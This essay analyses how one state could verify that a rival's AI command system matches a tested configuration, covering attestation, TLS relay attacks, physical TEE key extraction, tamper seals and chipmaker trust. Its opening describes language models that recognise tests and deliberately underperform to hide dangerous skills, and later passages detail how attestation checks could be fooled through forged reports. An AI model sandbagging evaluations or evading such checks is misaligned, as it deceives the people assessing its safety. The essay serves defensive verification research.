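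A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research by van der Weij and others on language models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model with that tendency could hide a dangerous skill from B's experts and use it later. Its weights would be identical in both places, so the hashes would match. Experts could find code that swaps models by reading it, but no line of code would reveal this tendency, and A may not know about it either. Imitating the military network closely would make the test harder to recognise, but B couldn't be sure that it had removed every clue.

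When something goes wrong, a match can rule out the possibility that A changed the system. Suppose that in March A's system recommends an attack after a single radar report, which it never did in B's trials. If the machine's records cover that day and the hashes match, A did not alter the system. The two states can then load the tested configuration into a sealed machine and replay the recorded inputs a thousand times. If the recommendation appears in 30 runs, the fault was present from the beginning and B's test missed it. If it never appears, the recording may be incomplete, or the model may have treated the replay as another test. Without the match, B would also have to suspect that A had changed the system, and replaying the tested configuration couldn't show what had run in March.

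## Proving which machine answered, and when

Suppose B sends A a nonce at noon and receives a valid attestation report two seconds later. Nobody could have predicted the nonce, so B knows that a chip signed the report within those two seconds. B doesn't know which building the chip is in or whether its machine is the one advising the officers. The measurement may also be old, because a machine that started six months ago still reports the hash taken at startup, under a new signature.

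Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp inside confidential VMs. An early version did not include a nonce, a random number from the user's device, in its attestation reports. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one VM once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch by putting a nonce in every report. An attacker can still forward a new nonce to a genuine machine to get a fresh report.

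### Binding the report to a connection

Most encrypted internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). In an opening exchange called the handshake, the two computers swap random numbers and public keys, calculate a shared secret, and use it to derive the session keys that will encrypt their data. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report so the client can check the server's software before sending anything private.

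The report has to be tied to that particular connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes the relay attack that is otherwise possible, in which one computer claims properties that belong to another computer under the same attacker's control. A could do this with a compliant machine in the basement and a different one in the command centre.

The usual defence is to put a hash of the connection's public key into the signed report, as in Tsyrulnikov's construction. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a version in which the VM generates a new key pair for every connection.

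### Seven bindings that failed

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a formal analysis of whether such bindings work. His group modelled attested TLS in ProVerif, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that defeats a stated security goal. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven bindings they compared. The early exporter in the table is a value that TLS can derive before the handshake completes.

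| What the report contains | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | No current use listed |
| A separate attestation nonce | No current use listed |
| The early exporter | No current use listed |
| The server's public key | No current use listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No current use listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Meta's service, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
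| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An IETF draft on attested TLS |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks, in which an attacker makes a client accept a report from one machine while the client's connection ends at another.

The cause is timing. Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the machine produces its report during the handshake, before the key that will encrypt the client's data exists. The report therefore can't contain anything derived from that key. Sardar and colleagues tentatively conclude that attestation during the handshake may never be able to provide a full binding on its own.

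According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker must first extract the private key that the genuine machine uses for the connection, for instance through physical access or a side channel. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers could make such a key predictable, so an attacker may not need to touch the hardware. They cite some AMD processors with a fault that meant they could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Meta generates a new key for every connection, which probably makes the attack harder because an old key would be useless. But an attacker who owns the machine, as A does, has many opportunities to try.

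### How makers and the IETF responded

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, published a security advisory on 23 March. Three days later the flaw entered the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry covers Cocos AI releases 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, for which no patch existed at the time. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI accepts the finding and says Meta's service and Contrast are also vulnerable.

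More responses came in the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its implementation in July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July. In September another company, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still count Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. In Meta's description, updated on 20 October, the VM produces its report while setting up the connection.

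Sardar points out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the audit of Meta's service missed the problem. The auditor, Trail of Bits, did recommend basing the attestation on the full record of handshake messages, which is stronger than adding a nonce.

The IETF has not settled on a replacement. A successor to the withdrawn draft keeps the report inside the handshake and adds another round of attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later round could be enough by itself and that the earlier one adds needless complexity. Their document is also only an Internet-Draft, without IETF endorsement, although the underlying research paper passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 security conference. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the responsible working group is building formal verification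 into its standards.

In attestation after the handshake, both ends already hold the session keys. In simplified form, the machine could then report

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ *n* ‖ *e*)

where *n* is the nonce and *e* is a value that both ends calculate from the secrets of the finished connection. Someone relaying messages has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine. The two connections have different secrets, so the *e* in the report won't match the client's. In April 2026 Sardar's group was still analysing its own proposal of this kind. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another design, tested on processors from the Chinese maker Hygon, which aims to bind the report to the session without changes to the service's TLS software.

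Van Lare prefers to attest each machine first and give a shared secret only to those that pass, so that a machine can authenticate its connection by proving it has the secret. He works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way. His main point, that the researchers broke a protocol and not the hardware, is correct. But the attacker in CVE-2026-33697 can already extract a key from a protected VM, and might be able to extract the shared secret too.

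These repairs would help B less than they help a WhatsApp user, who needs to know which machine will read their private messages. B only sends a nonce, which A can forward to the compliant machine in the basement without extracting any key. Even a perfect binding would confirm only that B's connection ends at that machine.

The binding is more useful if the officers' own consoles do the checking. A and B could agree that each console will show advice only from a machine whose report matches *r*. The manifest would then have to include the console software, and B would need an attestation report from every console. Those reports still would not stop an officer from reading a different screen.

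### Changes after the check

A can also cheat with a single machine by changing it after B has accepted a report. Harack and colleagues, writing about AI-enabled weapons, call this the software update problem. They note that remote attestation can't fully prevent it without a more complicated protocol or other supporting mechanisms.

A change can sometimes take effect without a new measurement. Trail of Bits found that Meta's Private Processing loaded some settings after the VM was measured. A malicious insider could have used those settings to make the VM run other code, and the attestation report would still have passed every check. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

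The simplest countermeasure is to repeat the check at times A can't predict. Suppose B's challenges arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and A runs a different configuration for *t* hours. The probability that no challenge arrives during that time is

P = e^(−λt)

If B sent one challenge an hour on average, A would have about an 85% chance of hiding a ten-minute change, but only a 0.25% chance of hiding a six-hour one. B would need about 18 challenges an hour to have a 95% chance of catching the ten-minute change. That may be too many for a command system if each one interrupts its work.

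B must also set a deadline for the answer. Without one, A could wait for a challenge, restart the machine with the tested configuration and then reply. Restarting a server and loading a terabyte of weights usually takes minutes, so a deadline of a few seconds would rule this out. A missed deadline could mean cheating or a power cut, so the two states would have to agree in advance on how many misses to tolerate.

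Meta handles a related problem with expiry dates. It reboots its VMs regularly and limits the life of each kind of software, to weeks for the base VM image and months for the models. It also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A and B could put an expiry date on the signed manifest so that A would periodically need B to renew its agreement, but this would not detect a change made between renewals.

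### A log of every model loaded

To reveal changes between checks, Harack and colleagues suggest that the hardware record a model's hash and the time in permanent storage whenever it loads the model into memory. B could request this log by remote attestation, or an inspector could read it on site. If A swapped models at 1 p.m. and swapped back at 2 p.m., the log would contain two extra entries.

An entry with a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte time takes 40 bytes, so a machine that loaded ten models a day for ten years would need only about 1.5 megabytes of storage. If the machine chained the entries together in a running hash, as it could with an agent's notes, A could not delete one without B noticing. A would probably insist on salted hashes, as in the manifest.

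The hard part is making the log complete. A chip stores weights as numbers in memory like any others, so A could disguise a model as ordinary data or overwrite the tested weights a few at a time. Baker and colleagues say it is an open problem how system software could verify where a model is in memory when the operator is trying to hide it. Harack and colleagues also doubt that anything beyond the chip's private key could secure the log. If A had extracted that key, it could sign a false log as easily as a false report.

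Cloudflare maintains a log for Meta that lists approved software, as Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute does. Meta's log also covers models and prompts, but it doesn't record what each machine has run.

### A challenge that only a loaded chip could answer

Harack and colleagues also propose a check that depends less on the chip's private key. B sends a random problem that requires the tested model's weights, and the chip has about 50 milliseconds to solve it. Even if A had extracted the signing keys from all its chips, it would still need a fast enough chip with the tested model already in memory. Harack and colleagues estimate that a chip running another model would need at least several seconds to load the tested one.

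We can check the estimate for a model with a trillion parameters, whose weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. We assume that the weights start in the server's main memory and travel to eight GPUs over links that each carry 64 gigabytes per second, roughly the nominal speed of a current server link. We also assume that each GPU can read its own memory at 8 terabytes per second.

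| How the weights reach the GPUs' processors | Combined speed | Time for 1,000 GB | Compared with 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over one link | 64 GB/s | 15.6 s | About 310 times as long |
| Over eight links at once | 512 GB/s | 1.95 s | 39 times as long |
| From the GPUs' own memory | 64,000 GB/s | 0.016 s | About a third as long |

Eight GPUs that already hold the model could read all of it within the 50-millisecond limit, but eight that had to load it first would take 39 times as long as the limit allows. To load it in time, A would need a combined speed of 20 terabytes per second.

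B doesn't have the model's weights, so it can't check the answers itself. Harack and colleagues suggest checking them later, in batches, on a neutral cluster that holds a copy of the model. B would generate each challenge just before sending it and would not know the right answer in advance, so A couldn't prepare even if it read all of B's communications.

They call the design of such a challenge an area for future work, because it would have to meet requirements that pull against each other. It must need the whole model, take no more than about 50 milliseconds and barely disturb the system's normal work. It must also have no shortcut, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose B asked for the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by the same random number *x*:

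*x*w₁ + *x*w₂ + … = *x*(w₁ + w₂ + …)

A could calculate the sum in brackets once, delete the weights, and answer every later challenge with a single multiplication. A good challenge would have to rule out every such trick, including ones nobody has thought of. Harack and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop the challenge in public, with rewards for anyone who breaks it.

A lighter version would use only a random portion of the weights, but it would need a shorter deadline. If each challenge used 1% of the model, the eight links could deliver those 10 gigabytes in about 20 milliseconds, so a machine that kept the tested model outside its GPUs would pass a 50-millisecond test. Reading the same portion from the GPUs' own memory takes about 0.16 milliseconds, so B could in principle set a much tighter limit.

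A could also answer the challenge correctly and still have room for other software. Eight B200s have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, so the tested model would leave 464 gigabytes free. A could put a second model there and let the officers use that one. An adapter would need far less space. B could ask A to fill the spare memory with random data and include that data in the challenge, but the system needs some of that space for its calculations.

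The challenge also doesn't stop the machine in the basement from answering. It only makes the deception more expensive, because A has to keep equally powerful hardware loaded and idle. Harack and colleagues propose challenging all of A's declared chips at once so that none can answer for another, but undeclared chips could still run the actual workload.

The timer also has to be close to the machine. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a site 5,000 kilometres away would use up the whole 50 milliseconds. B would need a trusted device near A's server, which is especially awkward on a network with no outside connection.

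### What a location proof adds

If B's experts recorded the keys of the machines they examined, B can already tell which chip signed a report, unless A has extracted a key. Commercial services have begun to do something similar. Trail of Bits found that Meta needed extra controls over which processors its clients would trust, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in Cloudflare's log.

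*TEE Anchor* (2026) goes further by proving which organisation a machine belongs to. If a customer trusts that organisation to keep attackers away from its hardware, the proof also protects against relay attacks, since these start with a compromised machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also argues that it matters where a protected machine runs. In B's case, though, the organisation is A, which B does not trust, so proof that the machine belongs to A would not reassure B.

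A proof of physical location would give B new information, such as whether A had moved an examined server from the command centre to a distant laboratory. One method uses response times. Nothing travels faster than light, so a machine that answers within *t* milliseconds can be no more than 150*t* kilometres away. But a chip needs time to sign, and each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. An ordinary attestation report could perhaps show which region the server is in, but not which building.

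A might refuse a more precise location check, because the exact position of a command system would help B to target it. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to tolerate only very coarse location checks on their AI chips. Even a proof accurate to a metre would not show which of two neighbouring servers supplies the officers' screens. Someone B trusts would have to go into the room and follow the cables to find out.

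## When the state being checked owns the hardware

An inspector could trace the cables and tell B which server supplies the officers' screens, but B would still depend on a private key inside that server. A keeps the server in its own building, can open it at any time, and has laboratories and maybe years in which to examine it. Makers of confidential-computing hardware didn't design it to withstand such an owner.

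### What the makers protect against

Commercial TEEs guard against hostile software and remote administrators, but rely on the data centre to prevent physical tampering. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that many services nevertheless adopt TEEs so that their users don't have to trust whoever operates the machines.

Intel states that the memory encryption in its servers gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection if that attacker alters data or restores old data, a limit it says it published in 2021. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes them too. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out what physical protection the machine has. But at A's headquarters, the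 guards would admit A's engineers and not B's inspectors.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to protect against physical access. A cloud company's staff can touch its servers, so a customer who wants protection from the company needs protection from physical attacks. B needs the same protection, but the makers don't claim to provide it.

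### The physical attacks of 2025

The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used about $50 of equipment in an attack called Battering RAM, which defeated Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing*, the researchers could read and change protected memory on the Intel machine, and an altered VM passed attestation as the genuine one on the AMD machine.

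In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University spent about $1,000 to obtain the key that an Intel SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports.

With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended this work to servers with the newer DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. They obtained attestation keys from Intel machines with fully trusted, up-to-date status, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without protection. On AMD's newest servers, they took a signing key from software inside a confidential VM. This key is different from the one the chip uses for attestation.

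All three attacks required physical access. According to a news report that Schneier quotes, TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A has both kinds of access to its own servers. Earlier research estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call vastly overestimated. A state laboratory could spend far more than either sum and would have no reason to publish what it found.

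Intel replied that the first two attacks were outside the scope of its protection and that it did not plan to list them in the public vulnerability catalogue. Intel took the same position on the newer servers, up to its Xeon 6 processors, in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported replies from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA.

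### New protections and new flaws

The weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a software update can't change these circuits. They expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel's older SGX for consumer processors had stronger encryption but covered only up to 512 megabytes. The server version had to cover a terabyte, so Intel gave up some of the protection. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

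Intel offers an integrity mode, which detects some kinds of interference with memory, on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with the faster of Intel's core types. It presents the mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but makes no such claim for WireTap. A and B could require the mode, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

Two later results needed no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. B can therefore no longer rely on AMD's version-specific keys to detect a return to old, flawed firmware on Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, and should refuse those processors.

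In August 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, another flaw in SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could use it to fake the signed report of which software a VM runs. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the server's built-in firmware, as a server's owner normally does. AMD issued a fix for its security firmware that month and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. B could insist on the update but would have no assurance about reports signed before A installed it.

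### What a stolen key allows

Suppose A has extracted the attestation key from the server in its command centre. B sends a nonce, *n*. An ordinary laptop in the same building writes a report with the expected measurement, *r*, and B's nonce, marks debug mode as off, and signs it:

σ = Sign(stolen key, *r* ‖ *n*)

All of B's checks succeed, although the tested configuration isn't running anywhere. B can't detect this from σ, because σ is the same signature that the chip would have made.

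More frequent challenges wouldn't help, since the laptop can answer each one in milliseconds. A separate report from the GPU wouldn't help either. Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own without extracting NVIDIA's key. Only the VM's report ties a GPU's report to the same machine, so once A can forge the VM's report, A can attach any GPU report to it. The proposed challenge, which only a chip holding the tested weights could answer in time, would still make cheating expensive, but nobody has designed it yet.

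After the sealed test, A could also take the test machine home, extract its key and use it to sign a second result with a better score. B could reject this result because it would lack B's countersignature. B might also ask to keep or destroy the processor.

Attestation keeps some value even if A could steal a key, because B can still detect changes that no one in A has prepared to hide. An engineer who installs an unapproved update, or a commander who has a safeguard removed without telling the government, probably has no forged report ready, so the next challenge would reveal the change.

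### How far per-chip keys and revocation help

Keysight explains that if a verifier accepts any genuine chip, a key leaked from one chip can be used to sign reports in place of any other chip. Each processor has its own attestation key, so stealing one doesn't expose the others, but such a verifier can't detect whether a report was signed with the stolen key.

B can narrow this by accepting only the machines its experts have examined. *TEE Anchor* recommends identifying a machine by its chip's permanent ID, because the attestation key changes with each firmware security update. The maker's certificate links each key to its chip's ID, so a key stolen from a spare server in a laboratory can't forge a report from the server in the command centre.

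| What A has extracted | What A can forge | How B can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The key of a chip that isn't on B's list | Reports from that chip | Refuse chips that aren't on the list |
| One version's key from a listed chip | Reports from that chip with that firmware version | Require newer firmware, which uses a new key |
| The root secret of a listed chip | Reports from that chip with any firmware version | Remove the chip from the list |

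Intel and AMD already have ways to certify which organisation controls a machine. Intel's method lets an owner sign a certificate for each of its machines, while AMD's is mainly for cloud providers. With TEE Anchor, any organisation can issue and withdraw such certificates for either maker's chips, so B could manage its own list without waiting for the maker to revoke a key. Checking a certificate takes about 5 milliseconds.

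However, revocation only works if B learns of the theft. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the server keeps producing valid reports. A firmware update replaces a stolen key, but A could repeat a physical attack after every update. TEE Anchor's threat model also excludes attackers who can physically reach the certified machines, and A can reach every machine on B's list. The list doesn't prevent an attack, but it forces A to attack the server in the command centre instead of any chip it can buy.

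### The record of hardware security

B can't safely assume that A would find the chosen server too hard to break. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and note several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' products. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the TPM, which had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA are among the companies whose secure boot has failed.

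Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, about one a week. Most of them probably wouldn't let anyone forge a report, and manufacturers can fix many of them with new firmware. But if A's system runs for five years, B should expect researchers to find serious flaws that nobody knew about at the time of the test.

Intel has used such counts to compare itself with its rivals. Intel (2026) says that from 2023 to 2025 AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did, and seven times as many in its root-of-trust firmware. One example it gives is EntrySign, a flaw Google researchers disclosed in March 2025 that could let an attacker forge updates to the internal code of several generations of AMD processors. These comparisons don't show that Intel's chips are safer against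 A, because the number of reported flaws depends partly on how hard people look. A count of catalogue entries would also miss Battering RAM and WireTap, since Intel planned no entry for either. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* says that outsiders have found no comparable failures on its latest platforms, even though Intel's notice on TEE.fail lists Xeon 6.

Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance* reports that the company addressed 21 hardware flaws in 2024, and according to Tom's Hardware, Intel says its own staff found all of its hardware issues that year. Intel presents this as a success, but Baker and colleagues read it as a sign that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They add that companies seldom pay more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw. A state could easily offer more and keep the flaw for itself.

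The record includes some successes. People could routinely bypass the secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years. This suggests that sustained effort can improve hardware security, although an iPhone's maker controls far more of the design than the buyer of an AI server does.

Replacing flawed chips would be easier for A than for a whole industry, because A has only a few servers to replace. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But A would still need a more secure chip to switch to.

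### Seals, cameras and inspections

If the chip can't keep A out, B can try to make sure any break-in would be detected. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures, tamper-evident cameras and inspections of a random sample of machines. Monitoring devices attached outside the chip would need similar protection.

If A extracted a server's key before B's experts first saw the server, a seal would protect an already compromised machine. B's experts would do better to choose new servers at random from a supplier's stock and seal them before A has unsupervised access to them. On Intel machines, they could also reset the stored platform information when the servers arrive, which *TEE Anchor* suggests as a way to remove anything that might later help someone forge reports.

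A seal shows that someone has opened the enclosure, but only when an inspector looks at it. If inspectors come every six months and A opens the server the day after a visit, A can send forged reports for nearly half a year. A might need forged reports only for the week of a crisis. Inspections would also require A to let B's people into a military building. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected state have for decades accompanied inspectors continuously. A could also bring the sealed servers to a room where the inspectors can't see the command centre.

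With only four servers, inspectors could check every seal, but for a larger system they would have to take samples. If A had opened one enclosure out of 100, an inspection of 20 chosen at random would include it 20% of the time. Inspecting a new random sample of 20 every three months for two years would raise the chance to about 83% (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83), if the damage stayed visible and A couldn't swap the enclosure between visits.

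Cameras could shorten the delay between an intrusion and its discovery. They would have to run without interruption, because an attack that takes three minutes could happen during a short power cut. B would also need evidence that the pictures are live and come from the right room, so each camera would need a signing key and protection against tampering. A camera is much simpler than an AI server, so both states can examine it more easily. A would probably let it show only the enclosure, and sending the pictures out of a classified building would be difficult.

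Repairs complicate this because A has to open the enclosure when a memory module fails, and A may not be able to wait for an inspector to fly in. A could instead keep sealed spare servers ready and leave the broken one closed until B's experts arrive.

### Enclosures that destroy a key

An enclosure could erase a key as soon as someone opened it. Some devices that banks use to store cryptographic keys already do this. The enclosure around A's server couldn't erase the processor's attestation key, because the processor derives that key from a secret built into the chip. The enclosure would need its own key, and B would accept a report only if both keys had signed it. If A broke in and extracted the processor's key, the enclosure's key would already be erased, so B would reject any reports A forged.

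A might accept this more readily than a joint key broker, because an accidental erasure would leave the AI system running. A would only be unable to prove what the system was until B's experts installed a new key. But if a power failure or an earthquake triggered the erasure during a crisis, B might mistake the sudden loss of attestations for cheating.

There is little evidence that such enclosures would work. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved research problem. An enclosure for an AI server has to let in power and network cables and let out more than ten kilowatts of heat, while a device that only stores keys can be small and almost completely closed. Yet one expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a component built to protect keys, they had broken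 its guarantees. A would have the same opportunity, since it could practise on identical enclosures before touching the one in the command centre. B could make this harder by building the enclosures itself and counting every one it delivers, but A would have to accept a box made by its rival around its command system.

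## Who makes the chips and holds the signing keys

Even if B built the enclosure itself, the company that made the processor inside could deceive B. Every attestation report relies on a certificate from the maker, which B can check only against the maker's root key. A state with authority over the maker could therefore obtain false reports without anyone opening the server, so seals and cameras would show no sign of tampering.

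### What a maker could do

A maker certifies a processor by signing a statement that links the chip's identity to a public key:

certificate = Sign(maker's root key, chip ID ‖ public key)

The chip maker could also certify a key that has never been inside a chip. Suppose A orders the maker to certify a key on a laptop under the ID of the server that B's experts examined. The laptop can then forge the server's reports, as it could with a stolen key. B's list of approved chips doesn't prevent this, because the server's ID is on the list.

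B could instead record the server's public key during the inspection and accept no other. Its experts would then have to return after every firmware update that changes the key. Even this would fail if the maker had kept a copy of the chip's secret, because the maker could then sign as the chip. Costan and Devadas (2016), in *Intel SGX Explained*, conclude from Intel's patents that Intel stores one of the two root secrets it puts into each processor, the one the processor uses to prove that it is genuine.

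Makers also sign firmware, and the chip runs any firmware with a valid signature. A maker working for A could write a version that always reports *r* and give it the same version number as the public release. Baker and colleagues note that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. Attestation should still detect cruder alterations, but B might have to take the chip apart and scan the memory holding the first firmware it runs to rule out a careful one.

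A maker could also make an honest A's machine fail B's check, even though its configuration had not changed. It could revoke the machine's certificate, refuse to certify its new key after an update, or switch off the online service that checks reports. B could store the certificates and revocation lists in advance, but it would then miss genuine revocations. A maker on A's side could decline to revoke a key it knew was stolen.

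### American chips and Chinese chips

If China were checking a system in the United States, the machine would probably have an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs. All its certificates would lead back to companies under US law. It isn't clear how far the US government could compel these companies to help. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would make a dead attacker's iPhone easier to unlock. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court settled the question. China couldn't safely assume that a company would refuse in a military matter, or that its cooperation would become public.

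In the other direction, the United States would be checking Chinese chips in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the United States would have to assume that the chipmaker would follow the state's instructions.

The problem changes if China runs its system on American chips:

| Chips | Machine's location | State best placed to compel the maker | Main worry |
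|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | United States, the prover | China accepts a forged report |
| Chinese | China | China, the prover | The United States accepts a forged report |
| American | China | United States, the verifier | China's machine leaks secrets, stops working or fails a check unfairly |

The last arrangement suits the verifier best, since China would have to break into the chip to forge a report. But it would require China to run a command system on hardware that its rival's companies designed, and China has spent two decades trying to avoid that kind of dependence.

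China published its specification for a Trusted Cryptography Module in 2007. The module does the job of a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes. China revised the national standard for the platform around it in 2022. Another standard, GB/T 40650 of 2021, describes a Trusted Platform Control Module, which starts before the main processor and measures its first firmware. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust that firmware unmeasured, as it does with ordinary measured boot, but it does have to trust whoever made the module.

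Some Chinese processors also support confidential VMs. Hygon's version, called CSV, runs on server chips derived from a design AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. Hygon signs its own certificates, so a US verifier would have to accept a root key held by a company that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2019.

The choice of hash function is easier to settle than the choice of chip. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions in parallel for commitments that need extreme credibility. China and the United States could put both a SHA3-256 hash and an SM3 hash on each line of the manifest. A cheat who wanted to substitute a different file would have to find one that matched both hashes.

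### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American company NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's location and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It didn't describe any backdoor found in an H20.

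NVIDIA replied within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its GPUs have kill switches or backdoors and argues that they shouldn't. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, calling such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The denial may well be true, but a Chinese buyer can't confirm it by examining the chip.

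Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people smuggling advanced chips into China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose the "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. One option is a ping that signals the chip's location. This does much less than a remote shutdown would, but the chip's owner can't easily tell what else a required mechanism does.

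Outsiders have struggled to learn whether such a mechanism is even possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Congressman Bill Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

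By then NVIDIA had confirmed it was working on a location tool, as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported in October. Around the start of December, NVIDIA announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Act was not yet law, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

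Trade continued on and off during the dispute. In December 2025 President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* says Beijing held back its companies' purchases for months before lifting its import ban. The chips are assembled in Taiwan, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) explains that they had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. This gave US agencies an opportunity to handle the chips, as a Chinese security officer would notice. NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s, Eastland reports.

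If China regards chips that report their location as a security risk, it will be just as suspicious of remote attestation, which reports what a chip is running. Both rely on a private key in the chip to sign a response to an outsider's request.

### Opening the design and the chip

The two states could try to rely less on the maker's honesty. Baker and colleagues describe four steps for each layer of the system, from software to hardware: someone discloses the design, the states check that the product matches it, experts look for faults, and the states fix or work around what they find.

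The software is the easier part. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than a thousand security flaws in it in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines that an attacker could target, few enough for experts from both states to read. An operating system built only for checking AI could also omit most of what a general-purpose one contains. Harack and colleagues suggest that either the rival states' engineers develop the software jointly or it be developed fully in public, with cash prizes for finding serious flaws. The public might find flaws that even great powers would miss.

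Disclosing a processor's design is harder, because it contains some of the most valuable trade secrets in the industry. The United States has spent years trying to keep this knowledge from China. Baker and colleagues think disclosure might give away less than it appears to, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. The states could also disclose only the security module, the part that holds the keys and signs reports. B would then have to confirm that the module controls the chip's security and isn't a decoy beside a hidden one.

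To check a chip against its disclosed design, a laboratory removes one layer at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. Software reconstructs the circuit from the images, and engineers compare it with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres wide. Baker and colleagues propose speeding up the work by stripping several copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scanning them all at once.

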